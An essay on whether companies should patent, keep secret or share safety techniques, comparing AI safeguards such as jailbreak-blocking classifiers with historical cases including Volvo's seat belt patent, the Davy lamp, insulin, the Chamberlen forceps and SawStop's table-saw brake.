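# Proprietary AI safety techniques and the ethics of competing on safety

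## What a safety technique is and how a company can own or share it

A safety technique, such as the seat belt, is a method, tool or design that makes harm from a product less likely or less severe. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers alignment methods, which train or check a model so that it behaves as its developers intend, and safeguards, which are protections that developers place around a model after training. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, invent many of these techniques while competing for the same customers. A lab with a new technique can patent it, keep it secret, publish it, advertise it, or combine some of these choices. The ethical question is which choices a company can defend when the technique would also make its rivals' products safer.

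A safety technique is different from a safety finding, which is the discovery that a hazard or flaw exists. For example, the discovery that a certain phrasing gets a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas is a finding, and a filter that blocks the answer is a technique. The two often appear in the same paper, but withholding a finding leaves others exposed to a danger they may not know about, while withholding a technique makes it harder for them to fix a danger they may already know about.

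### Three examples from AI

Training from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of answers from a model and picking the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

To train a model to follow a set of principles, a developer first writes them in ordinary language. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and the developer trains it on the improved answers. A model also does much of the comparing of answers that people would otherwise do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version Constitutional AI.

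A filter screens the main model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can block it partway. The developers wrote rules for which content to allow and forbid, generated artificial training examples from those rules, and added large pools of harmless text so that the filters would not block innocent questions.

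It is not always clear what counts as a safety technique. Human feedback made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, and it also made them much better products. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, argues more generally that research into safer systems also makes them more reliable, so "safety" work and "capabilities" work are hard to tell apart. Such work is called dual-use, a term that also covers safety research useful to attackers.

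### One filter, seven arrangements

Suppose a company, Alder, spends two years and $20 million on a filter that checks a chatbot's answer every few words and cuts it off if it starts giving instructions for a weapon. Alder now has a method, the code, a million labelled training examples, and knowledge of which settings work. Its rival, Birch, sells a chatbot without such a filter. Alder could own or share the filter in any of the following ways.

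| Arrangement | Who may use the filter | What outsiders learn | Can Alder go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Alder and those it permits, in countries where it holds the patent | The method, often 18 months after filing | It can permit use or let the patent lapse, but cannot make the method secret again |
| Trade secret | Alder, those it tells in confidence, and anyone who works the method out honestly | Nothing, barring a leak or reverse engineering | Yes, by publishing, though delay may cost it a patent |
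| Publication without a patent | Anyone, unless another patent covers it | As much as Alder prints | No |
| Royalty-free licence | The licensees, without paying | What the patent shows, plus anything Alder adds | Only as the licence terms allow |
| Patent pledge | Anyone who meets the stated conditions | What the patent shows | Sometimes; the law is unsettled |
| Patent pool | Members, and outsiders who take a licence | What the patents show | On the terms of the pool agreement |
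| Dedication to the public | Anyone, unless another patent covers it | What the patent shows | No |

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others using an invention. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, patents usually last 20 years from filing and apply country by country. In exchange, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough that a person of ordinary skill in the field could reproduce it. The invention must also be new and non-obvious compared with the prior art, meaning what was already public. Many countries generally exclude computer programs from patent protection, and some require an invention to have a "technical character", so Alder might get its patent in one country and fail in another.

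If it succeeds, Birch can read how the filter works and may not use it. The same holds if Birch's engineers arrived at an identical filter on their own, having never heard of Alder's. Birch would then have to strip a working safeguard out of its product, or pay, or hope that Alder does not sue. (Enforcement is up to the owner; no patent office goes looking for infringers.)

Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no registration and has no time limit. Under WIPO's *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation*, information qualifies if people in the business do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pooley (2013), in *Trade Secrets*, called secrecy the form of protection that businesses use most. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it lets Birch discover the same method independently, or buy a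 product and take it apart. A filter that runs only on Alder's own servers is hard to take apart, so secrecy may last a while. Still, Birch is no worse off than if Alder had never existed, which is not true under a patent.

Secrecy carries a risk for Alder too. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets notes that a secret does not count as prior art, so Birch could invent the filter later and patent it. Alder might then need Birch's permission to expand its own use of the filter.

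Publishing the method removes most of that risk. Companies sometimes publish for this reason, a tactic known as defensive publication, because a patent office should then refuse later applications for the same thing. Birch does not need a licence to use a published, unpatented idea. Copyright covers the wording of Alder's paper and its code but not the method, so Birch can write its own version.

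The exception is someone else's patent. WIPO notes that a laptop can involve hundreds of inventions, and a filter might likewise contain a component that a third company patented years ago. That company might also have applied for a patent shortly before Alder published. Many patent offices keep applications confidential for 18 months, so neither Alder nor Birch could know about the application. Alder cannot make its paper secret again, but some countries give inventors a grace period, usually six to twelve months, to apply for a patent after disclosure.

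### Giving away a patent

The remaining arrangements all start from a patent and relax the owner's exclusive rights. A licence is permission to use the invention, and it may limit the purpose, the territory and the number of years. A royalty-free licence is free of charge but can keep the other limits. It only allows Birch to do what it could have done anyway if Alder had published the invention without patenting it.

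A patent pledge is a promise to the public at large. In *Patent Pledges*, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2015) defines it as a voluntary commitment to limit the enforcement of patents, made without direct payment. Tesla announced in 2014 that it would not sue anyone who used its technology "in good faith", and Toyota opened nearly 5,700 fuel-cell patents six months later. Ford offered about 1,650 patents in 2015 but promised nothing about fees, and Contreras treats its offer as little more than an invitation to negotiate. Pledges often carry conditions. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, but excludes anyone who asserts a claim against the company or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

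It is legally unsettled whether a company can withdraw a pledge, and the leading case went against those who wanted to hold a company to one. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and that autumn it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in London. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal article, describes the ruling as the first judicial analysis of such pledges.

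The High Court held in July 2024 that Moderna had validly revoked its patent pledge (Contreras, 2024, *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*). The judge read the standard warning about "forward-looking statements" that American companies attach to press releases as reserving a right to change course. The pledge therefore ended in March 2022, 14 months before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. Contreras thinks the judge gave the boilerplate far too much weight, and other courts may agree with him. It also hurt the defence that Pfizer and BioNTech did not claim to have relied on the pledge (High Court of Justice, 2024, *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc*). A rival that had rebuilt its product around a pledged safety technique would have a better argument.

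Contreras argued in 2015 that reliance should determine whether a pledge binds its maker. On his scheme, a pledge meant to get others to adopt a technology should be binding, while a philanthropic pledge, made mostly for good publicity, seldom should be. This is a problem for safety pledges, because if Alder frames its pledge as a gift to humanity, Birch may be less able to enforce it than if Alder had openly tried to make its filter the industry standard.

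Pledges can also stop working without anyone revoking them. Hitachi pledged a recycling patent to a shared scheme in 2011, but by mid-2012 the scheme's catalogue no longer listed it, so nobody could tell which patent Hitachi had meant. A patent's new owner may also refuse to honour an earlier promise. N-Data bought a networking patent whose previous owner had promised to license it for a flat fee of $1,000. N-Data refused to honour that promise until it settled a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission.

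Patent pools are useful when a product needs patents from many owners. The Japan Patent Office (2009) quotes the American definition of a pool: an agreement among two or more patent owners to license patents to one another or to third parties. A chapter from the US Department of Justice, *Antitrust Analysis of Portfolio Cross-Licensing Agreements and Patent Pools*, explains that pools spare a manufacturer from negotiating separate licences and paying multiple royalties. If Alder owned the output filter and another lab owned the best input filter, a pool could let both labs and Birch use both filters, though they might still have to pay for access.

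Dedicating a patent to the public is the most binding way to share it. The US patent statute, as published by govinfo, lets an owner give up the whole term of a patent or only its final years. Alder could keep exclusive rights to the filter for five years and give up the rest of the term. The accompanying regulation, eCFR's *Statutory disclaimers, including terminal disclaimers*, makes the dedication binding on the owner and on anyone who later acquires the patent. The dedication covers only the US patent, so Alder would have to deal separately with any patents it held in other countries.

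### What a free licence leaves out

If Alder granted Birch a royalty-free licence, Birch would be allowed to build the filter but would still lack the million training examples, the code and the know-how. Patent law requires enough disclosure for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, but according to WIPO's guide, an applicant can often keep closely related information secret. The guide also lists knowledge of failed attempts as a possible trade secret, because it lets a competitor avoid the same mistakes. Without that knowledge, Birch would have to make those mistakes itself, and might spend a year building a filter that blocks so many chemistry students that Birch switches it off.

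Real pledges have the same gap. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh observes that the pledge does not affect OpenAI's rights under copyright, trade secret and contract law, including those over its source code.

How much the missing pieces matter depends on the technique and on the rival. A large lab could probably rebuild a simple method from a good description. A small company might get very little from the patent alone, and so might any company trying to rebuild a filter whose quality comes mostly from its data. Volvo's three-point seat belt was easier to share because any competitor could remove one from a car and measure it.

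### Patenting, withholding and advertising

Three acts need separate judgement. Patenting gives a company the power to stop others. Withholding keeps from them something they would need in order to use the technique. Advertising presents the technique to customers as a reason to buy. Alder can do any one of these without the others:

- It patents the filter, releases the code and data, licenses everyone for free and never mentions the filter in its marketing.
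- It files no patent, keeps the filter secret and tells customers nothing about it.
- It publishes everything without a patent, then runs advertisements about how well its chatbot resists misuse.

Companies often combine these practices, but some combinations cause problems. Alder cannot patent a method and keep it secret for long, because the application will normally become public, but it can patent the method and withhold the data. It can also advertise a secret filter, though customers can then do little to check the claim. An objection to one practice does not automatically apply to another. For example, the complaint that Alder is blocking Birch does not apply when Alder advertises a method that Birch is free to copy.

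All three acts raise the problem of who pays, because any number of people can use knowledge at the same time once it is public. WIPO explains that competitors can then benefit without sharing the cost, so inventors hold back or keep their inventions secret, and that patents are meant to correct this by giving the inventor temporary exclusive rights. If Alder gives its complete filter away, Birch might install for $1 million what cost Alder $20 million, and Alder's investors may ask why they should fund the next one. If Alder shuts Birch out, Birch's chatbot stays more dangerous. Exclusion from most inventions hurts customers, who pay more or settle for an inferior product, but exclusion from a filter against weapons instructions also hurts people who never bought a chatbot from either company.

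## Volvo and the three-point seat belt

People who want companies to share safety techniques often point to Volvo. The Swedish carmaker owned a patent on the three-point seat belt, and there is no sign that it ever charged a rival for using it. Volvo is often credited with inventing the belt in 1959 and saving a million lives by giving the patent to its competitors, but other people had built three-point belts earlier, and most drivers did not wear one until governments required them to.

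### The power company's belt

Sweden's seat belt work began at Vattenfall, the state electricity producer, which was worried about the safety of its own staff. In the early 1950s it had about 1,500 company vehicles, and its travel accidents rose sharply between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall's own history, the company asked its vehicle suppliers for belts, but they argued that a belt would frighten motorists into thinking cars were dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then designed one themselves. Their tests included dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane.

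They settled on a single diagonal strap that ran from above the shoulder to a low point beside the opposite hip. This remained the usual belt in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s. *70 Years of Success*, a history by the seat belt manufacturer Autoliv, mentions that Vattenfall licensed the design to the small firm that later became Autoliv. Volvo was therefore not the first Swedish company to let others make its seat belt, although it is unclear whether Vattenfall charged for the licence.

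The idea reached Volvo through Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised Vattenfall and knew Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's president from 1956. By 1958 some Volvos came with the Vattenfall belt as standard. Vattenfall ended its project in 1959 and left industry to develop the two-point belt into a three-point one (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, *The Seat Belt*, 2000).

### Why one strap injured people

A lap belt holds the hips but lets the chest and head swing forward. Many early belts also had a buckle over the stomach, and the buckle could injure internal organs in a high-speed crash, according to *Nils Bohlin*, Lemelson-MIT's short biography of the Volvo engineer who designed the three-point belt.

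A diagonal belt has the opposite fault, because it holds the chest but leaves the hips free. Volvo began investigating accidents systematically in 1958. *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981) reports that the investigators soon found the diagonal belt did too little to stop people being thrown out of the car or sliding forward under the strap ("submarining"). *3-point safety belt from Volvo* (Volvo Cars, 2009) adds that the buckle sat at ribcage height and damaged soft organs.

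The idea of combining a chest strap with a lap strap dates back to at least 1903, when a Frenchman, Gustave-Désiré Leveau, patented a harness with both. In 1955 the Americans Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven received a patent for a combined shoulder and lap belt. Its buckle sat in the middle of the body, according to the NZ Herald.

Engineers call this type of belt a Y-belt. The chest and lap straps meet at the buckle, and another length of webbing connects the buckle to the car. In a crash the body pushes against the chest strap, which pulls on the buckle. Because the buckle can move, it may drag the lap strap off the pelvis and into the abdomen, where the load can injure the organs and the lower spine. The wearer can cause the same problem by shifting the buckle to a more comfortable position.

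Bohlin had designed ejection seats at Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. In his belt, the chest and lap straps form a V pointing towards the floor, meeting beside the hip, below the hip joint, at a buckle fixed to the car. The chest strap cannot lift the lap strap, so the load stays on the ribcage and pelvis, which can take it. His American patent, *Safety belt*, also deals with a weakness of earlier combined belts, which put much of the load on the seat's backrest. The backrest could bend forward, or the whole seat could tear loose. Bohlin attached all three points to the body or floor of the car and ran one continuous strap through the buckle so the wearer could fasten it with one hand.

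By 1981 Bohlin estimated that Volvo had investigated 50,000 accidents, about half of them involving belts, and had found almost no abdominal injuries from its own design. He said Y-belts had caused the injuries that other researchers reported. He was judging his own invention, but Swedish regulators came to share his view and in effect excluded the Y-belt in 1966.

### A narrow patent

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958 and for an American one on 17 August 1959. The US Patent Office granted the American patent, No. 3,043,625, on 10 July 1962 and listed the Griswold patent as earlier work. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office recalls in *Life-saving invention* that it was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, because another type of three-point belt already existed.

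The American patent covered only some three-point belts. Its main claim describes a chest strap and a hip strap that form a continuous sling, with the junction between them fastened to a mounting on the floor. A belt with its buckle on a length of webbing, or with two separate straps, would probably have fallen outside that claim. Volvo is fairly modest about the invention. Its 2009 account calls the belt a demonstration of "geometrical perfection" more than a cutting-edge innovation. *The three points that saved one million lives*, by the truck maker Volvo Group, says that someone presented Volvo with a prototype, which Bohlin then perfected.

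Another Swedish firm, the saddlery Bröderna Ottosson in Klippan, did try to own the three-point belt. It applied for a patent on a Y-belt in 1957 and received it in 1961. Autoliv's predecessor, which also wanted to make three-point belts, got the patent invalidated in 1965 by showing that Saab's rally cars had used such belts before the application. Volvo's patent claimed a more specific design, so the same evidence might not have defeated it, but any challenger would have had plenty of prior art to cite.

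### What Volvo gave up, and when

Volvo says it "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. Lemelson-MIT puts the decision around 1963, when every new Volvo had front seat belts. Neither source cites a document to support its account.

No licence, public announcement or press report from the time appears to have surfaced. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction looked into the story in 2021, and every account it quotes is from 2009 or later. It traced the best-known quotation, that the belt "had more value as a free life saving tool" than as a source of profit, to a 2013 article by a British car dealer. It is harder to explain why Bohlin never mentions a free patent in two long papers, the one from 1981 and Bohlin (1977), *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*. In them he describes how other manufacturers took up Volvo's design and gives regulators part of the credit.

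The release may still have happened. Volvo's features spread, and nobody reports a lawsuit or a royalty demand. But the form of the release is unclear. Volvo could have granted free licences, made a public pledge, or never enforced the patent. In the last case, its competitors would have had to hope that Engellau's successor as president would not enforce it either.

The date also affects how much Volvo gave up. Volvo had no American patent to enforce until July 1962, so in the United States a release in 1959 would have been a promise not to enforce a patent it did not yet have. If Volvo decided in 1963, its competitors spent about four years without knowing whether they could safely copy the belt. In either case the American patent would have expired in July 1979, because US patents then lasted 17 years from grant.

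### How far the free patent spread the belt

Bohlin's papers contradict Volvo Cars' claim elsewhere that after the release the belt was "very soon" in virtually every car worldwide. Until the mid-1960s the diagonal belt was the most common type in Sweden, and three-point belts were almost entirely confined to Volvos. Low demand for belts does not explain this, since by 1962 more than 60% of Swedish cars had some kind of belt in front. When belt makers moved on from the diagonal belt, several chose the Y-belt, which Bohlin says was simpler to install and easier to market.

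The Klippan firm held its own patent but switched to Volvo's design in 1964, which is the best evidence that openness helped. In Sweden, regulation completed the shift to Volvo's design. The rules of July 1966 in practice ruled out the Y-belt and barred the diagonal belt from seats next to a door. From the 1969 model year, new cars had to have approved three-point belts in front.

These rules suggest that the free patent may have mattered most for regulation. If Volvo had enforced it, the Swedish authorities would have been steering every carmaker towards a design that one of them owned, and they might have hesitated or told Volvo to license it. No record shows that they considered this problem, but a regulator can more easily require a technique that nobody has to pay for.

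Volvo also gave regulators evidence. In 1967 Bohlin published a study of more than 28,000 accidents involving Volvos, in which the belt cut injuries by more than half at lower speeds and by about half at higher speeds. (Lemelson-MIT gives a reduction of up to 75%.) A US equipment standard effective from January 1968 called for upper-body restraint in new cars, and the requirement survived a dispute over whether to keep it. Bohlin believed that his study had played a decisive role, and that it had also influenced Australia's decisions in 1969 and 1970 to make drivers wear belts. One weakness of his figures is that people who chose to buckle up in the 1960s may have driven more carefully than those who did not. Even so, the study gave regulators a reason to believe that the belt worked, which a free patent alone would not have done.

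Putting belts in cars did not get people to wear them. Nelson (1971), in *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States*, searched General Motors' files for collisions in which someone had worn a lap-shoulder belt and found only 160 cases, in which 99% of the wearers had minor injuries or none. The table combines Bohlin's figures for Sweden and the United States with German figures from *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA).

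| Who | When | Wearing a belt | Rules and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front seats of Volvos in Sweden | 1965/66 | 25–30% | Three-point belt standard since 1959 |
| Front seats of Volvos in Sweden | 1971/72 | About 40% | Belts compulsory in new cars, wearing voluntary |
| Front seats of newer Volvos in Sweden | Just before 1975 | About 70% | Retracting belts and warning reminders |
| Front seats of Volvos in Sweden | 1975 | About 95% | Wearing compulsory from 1 January |
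| US motorists with belts in their cars | 1978 | 18.5% | Equipment rule since 1968, no state law on wearing |
| German motorists | Before August 1984 | About 60% | Wearing compulsory since 1976, no fine |
| German motorists | After August 1984 | Over 90% | Fine of 40 marks |

The Swedish rows cover only Volvos, and Bohlin noted that their occupants wore belts more often than other Swedes. Even among them, only about a quarter wore the belt six years after it became standard. Better design accounts for some of the later rise. Volvo found that belts that retract and tighten automatically raised use by about 25%, and that a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by 64%. In Germany, a fine soon raised belt use to a level it had not reached in eight years of a legal requirement without a penalty.

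### The million lives

Bohlin's 2002 obituary in the Los Angeles Times, *Nils Bohlin, 82; Swede Invented Lifesaving 3-Point Car Safety Belt*, credited the belt with saving up to a million lives. Volvo Cars put the number at "many hundreds of thousands" in 2009, and Volvo Group now says at least a million. None of these figures comes with a calculation.

The National Inventors Hall of Fame, in *Nils I. Bohlin*, cites an official estimate that seat belts save over 4,000 lives a year in the United States. At that rate, they would save 160,000 lives in forty years, so a worldwide total of a million would require about 840,000 more in other countries. That is conceivable, since the United States has only a small share of the world's drivers. But the annual rate cannot have been steady, because so few Americans wore belts in the 1970s, and the estimate may include other types of belt. The figure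 of a million is best treated as a plausible order of magnitude.

The bigger problem is that Volvo Cars, in *A heritage of safety innovations*, attributes over one million saved lives to its decision to waive its patent rights. That is a much stronger claim than saying that belts have saved a million people. Testing it would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if Volvo had enforced the patent. Some carmakers would then have paid for a licence, and others would have fitted Y-belts or lap belts, which also save lives. In 1976 the Dutch road safety institute SWOV even concluded that lap belts and three-point belts differed too little in effectiveness to justify preferring either. Bohlin objected that SWOV had lumped good three-point belts together with bad ones.

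The timing greatly weakens Volvo's version. New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984, the same year that Germany introduced its fine for not wearing one. The American patent would have expired five years earlier, and every carmaker could have used the design whatever Volvo had decided. Most of the lives that belts have saved in those two countries were therefore probably saved too late for the waiver to have made a direct difference. The waiver more likely had its effect in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when it may have made the equipment rules easier to write and cheaper to meet. That could still have saved many thousands of lives, but nobody has estimated the number.

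### What it cost Volvo

The car website Jalopnik wrote in 2013 that the belt "probably could have netted Volvo a fortune on patents alone". That fortune would have been hard to foresee in 1959, because customers were sceptical of the belt, rival manufacturers were content with cheaper designs, and the patent was narrow. Royalties would have become valuable only later, once regulators began to require belts of this kind. By releasing the patent early, Volvo gave up a chance of that income without being able to know how large it would be.

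Volvo also gave up the chance to be the only company selling the safest belt. That loss looks small, because its competitors left it with a near-monopoly for several years anyway. Volvo also had a commercial reason to want imitators. Carmakers had told Vattenfall that belts would scare buyers. If only Volvos had belts, customers might conclude that Volvos were more dangerous than other cars, and that worry would fade once every carmaker offered them.

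Volvo still led in safety after sharing the belt. Bohlin reported about 9 occupant deaths per 100,000 Volvos in use in Sweden in 1979, compared with 19 for all cars. Some of that gap may reflect who bought Volvos and how they drove.

Releasing the patent suited Volvo's existing brand. Volvo had called safety the fundamental principle of its construction work in its 1936 sales handbook, and Priceonomics says the company was already promoting itself as a safety-conscious carmaker when it hired Bohlin. Volvo Cars still uses the release in its marketing. In *Safety is in our DNA*, it tells prospective buyers about the shared patent and the million lives saved, then introduces the new "multi-adaptive" belt in its electric EX60 in the next sentence. Over more than sixty years, the free patent may well have been worth more to Volvo in reputation than it would have been in royalties, though no one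 can put a figure on either.

### Whether the motive matters

Volvo's motives were probably mixed. One of Engellau's relatives had died in a road accident, partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt, and Bohlin said Engellau personally believed in seat belts. Engellau also had a commercial motive, because Volvo used safety to sell its cars.

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does the right thing, but that the act has no moral worth because he does it for profit and not from duty. John Stuart Mill held that a motive affects how we should judge the person but not whether the act was right. Volvo is a harder case than the shopkeeper because concern for lives and concern for sales both favored releasing the patent. How much credit Volvo deserves on Kant's view depends on whether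 Engellau would still have released the patent if it had hurt the company, and nothing on record settles that.

The belt protects a passenger in a competitor's car equally well whatever Volvo's motives were. Volvo was right to share the design, and the result is no less good because Volvo also benefited. Mixed motives matter more when others want to rely on the company in future, because a business that shares when it has little to lose may stop when it has more to lose.

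Volvo's later conduct is also mixed evidence. The company applied for a patent on another seat belt arrangement in the early 1980s, and it describes its side-impact protection system as patented. This does not show that Volvo kept others from using these inventions, but the company does not claim to have given them away, as it does with the three-point belt. In 2019, however, *Car and Driver* reported that Volvo would share its crash research and computer modelling with universities and other carmakers. Volvo's open online library now includes Bohlin's 1977 and 1981 papers. He had already presented both at public conferences, so accident research that only Volvo had would be a more useful part of such a release.

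## Other safety inventions that were given away, sold or kept secret

Volvo shared a design that its competitors were slow to want. Humphry Davy took no patent on his lamp for coal miners. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent rights for a dollar each. The Chamberlen family hid its obstetric forceps for more than a century, and SawStop patented a brake for table saws and has mostly kept it for its own products. (Insulin is a treatment more than a safety technique, but its owners faced the same choice.)

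| Invention | Who could use it | Price of permission | How soon rivals had it | What else held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davy lamp, 1815 | Anyone | Nothing | Within months | Dim light, damaged gauze, poor ventilation in mines |
| Insulin, 1922 | Makers with a licence from the University of Toronto | A royalty, plus testing of batches | One to two years | Making it in quantity |
| Chamberlen forceps, about 1600 | The family and a few buyers | Whatever the family asked | Over a century | The skill needed to use them |
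| SawStop brake, 1999 | SawStop's customers | About 8% of a saw's wholesale price at first, later usually no licence at all | Most still lack one | Cost, false alarms, fear of lawsuits |

### A free lamp and a secret instrument

Miners in Davy's day worked by candles and open lamps, which could ignite the methane that seeps out of coal. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys in 1812, and a local society later asked Davy, the best-known chemist in Britain, for help. By the end of 1815 he had found that a flame will not normally pass through fine wire gauze, because the metal draws off heat and keeps the gas on the far side too cool to catch fire. He surrounded the flame of an oil lamp with a cylinder of gauze, and miners were trying the lamp by January 1816.

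John Buddle, a colliery manager, told Davy that a patent on his safety lamp could have earned him £5,000 to £10,000 a year. Davy replied that his only aim was to serve humanity. The coal owners still gave him silver plate worth about £2,500, and the Crown made him a baronet. Because Davy had not patented the lamp, any competent metalworker could make it without asking him. George Stephenson, the future railway engineer, had built a safety lamp at about the same time, and their supporters argued bitterly over who came first. But Davy had no patent he could use to stop miners using Stephenson's lamp, and both types stayed in use.

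A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that deaths in the mines of Durham and Northumberland rose from 447 in the 18 years before the lamp to 538 in the 18 years after it. Coal output also grew, so the risk per ton may well have fallen. But mine owners used the lamp to work seams they had thought too gassy, and some relied on it when they should have improved the ventilation. The gauze rusted, and a strong draught could push the flame through it.

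The Chamberlen family, by contrast, kept the obstetric forceps secret. Peter Chamberlen, a surgeon in London from a family of Huguenot refugees, probably devised them around 1600. The practitioner placed two curved blades one at a time on either side of the baby's head, locked them together and pulled. When a baby was stuck, practitioners without forceps usually used a hook, killing the child in the hope of saving the mother. According to tradition, the family carried the forceps in a large gilded box, blindfolded the mother and worked under a sheet.

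In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered to sell the secret to the French obstetrician François Mauriceau for 10,000 crowns. Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen failed, the woman died, and he went home without a sale. He then translated Mauriceau's textbook into English and apologised in the preface for keeping his method back. He wrote that his father and brothers lived by it too, so he could not publish it "without injury to them". Companies still make a version of this argument when they say that disclosure should take into account the people who would lose income from it.

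Descriptions of forceps appeared in English print only in the 1730s, after others had built similar instruments. A patent would have expired much sooner, since the standard English term from 1624 was 14 years, although patents did not yet require inventors to explain how their inventions worked. Nobody knows how many deaths the secret caused. Unskilled use of forceps injured mothers and babies, and most births did not need them, but when they were needed, the family's competitors often had nothing better than the hook.

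### Insulin for a dollar

In 1922 researchers in Toronto had an extract of animal pancreas that kept diabetic children alive. In January 1923 three of them, Frederick Banting, Charles Best and James Collip, sold their American patent rights to the University of Toronto for $1 each, though patients still had to buy their insulin.

The insulin researchers could have published their method and patented nothing, as Davy had. They told the university's president that they wanted a patent so that nobody else could patent the method and gain a monopoly. The patent also let the university control quality. The university made licensees submit their insulin for testing, because a weak batch could let a patient fall into a coma and one that was too strong could lower blood sugar enough to kill.

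Permission alone would not have produced much insulin. When Collip tried to make larger batches in early 1922, he lost the ability to make a potent extract at all, and the team needed weeks to recover it. The university gave Eli Lilly, an American drug company, a year of exclusive rights in the United States in exchange for help with production. Lilly's chemists found a better way to purify the extract, and the company applied for a patent on it. This worried the university, because Lilly's patent could have created the monopoly that the first patent was meant to prevent. The university eventually licensed several manufacturers, and by late 1923 insulin was widely available in North America.

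The arrangement did not bind later inventors, and drug companies patented longer-acting and genetically engineered insulins. American list prices for insulin rose steeply in the 2000s and 2010s, decades after the Toronto patents had expired.

### SawStop and the industry that turned it down

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat surface. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that these blades caused about 49,000 medically treated injuries in 2017. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), only about 9% were amputations, but they accounted for more than half of the estimated $3.97 billion cost.

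Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent attorney and amateur woodworker, invented his brake in 1999. The saw puts an electrical signal on the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and a block of aluminium slams into the teeth. The blade stops and drops below the table. Gass became known for demonstrating this with a hot dog, which came away with barely a nick. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that the brake tends to ruin the blade and that replacing the parts takes about 15 minutes.

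Gass first tried to license the brake, asking manufacturers from 2000 for about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. SawStop later sued them for boycotting it. *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (Agee, 2015) sets out SawStop's allegations, which the appeals court had to assume were true at that stage of the case. According to SawStop, Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to a royalty that started at 3%, then stopped replying when asked to fix an ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker allegedly offered 1% and wanted SawStop to take on the legal risks. SawStop also alleged that the manufacturers had agreed at a trade meeting in October 2001 not to adopt the brake. If one company sold a saw with a brake, people injured on other saws could argue in court that those saws were needlessly dangerous.

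SawStop lost the case in 2018, in a second opinion by Agee, because it had sued too late. No court decided whether the boycott had happened.

The manufacturers' trade group denied it. In the Power Tool Institute's *Petition CP03-2 Public Meeting Held May 30, 2006* (2006), its lawyer told CPSC that each company had judged the brake for itself and found it unproven. Wet wood could set it off, and each false alarm would cost the user $69 to $89 for a cartridge and up to $150 for a blade. The lawyer said Gass wanted an 8% royalty, or $24 on a saw that wholesales for $300, for what was then a prototype. Gass also would not cover the manufacturers if the brake failed, insisted on owning any improvements they made, and refused to sell them a finished saw to test. Both sides had money at stake, but they agree that he asked for 8% and that nobody signed.

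### From offering licences to refusing them

SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, and its attitude to licensing changed. The tool reviewer Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, quotes letters that a smaller manufacturer, Grizzly, had given to CPSC. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly that any royalties would be less than SawStop could earn by selling the same number of saws itself. He promised licences to everyone on equal terms if the government made brakes compulsory. Grizzly asked again in August 2023, and SawStop's chief executive answered, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." Grizzly chose which letters to release, but these are hard to read as anything but refusals. Stanley Black & Decker told CPSC that SawStop had also turned down Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009.

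Meanwhile, Gass campaigned to make brakes compulsory. He petitioned CPSC in 2003 and later gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators. At a meeting in March 2011, recorded in CPSC's *Log of Meeting* (2011), SawStop defended the 8% as a fair return on its investment and estimated the cost to buyers of ordinary saws at about $100. Commissioner Robert Adler replied that he opposed giving any one company a windfall through regulation.

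SawStop has a good answer to some of the criticism. It offered the brake to the whole industry before it sold any saws, then paid to develop the technology its rivals had dismissed. It gave CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations of the brake, none of which had ended in a severe injury. Gass told regulators in 2006 that he saw making the brake available to all consumers as an ethical issue. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have had some reason to fear a rule pushing every competitor to build a brake.

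Critics reply that such a rule would not harm a company with enough patents, because its competitors would need its permission. SawStop had more than 100 patents. Stanley Black & Decker quoted Gass as admitting that "we've tried to patent everything that we could" to stop others from using the technology without a licence.

### The ban on Bosch's saw

Bosch built a competing saw, the REAXX, which used an explosive cartridge to pull the blade below the table. The blade survived, and each $100 cartridge could be used twice, so an accident or a false alarm cost the owner less than it did on a SawStop. According to Fine Homebuilding's *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit* (2016), Bosch said the saw used patented technology from its own engineers and the Power Tool Institute and infringed nobody's rights.

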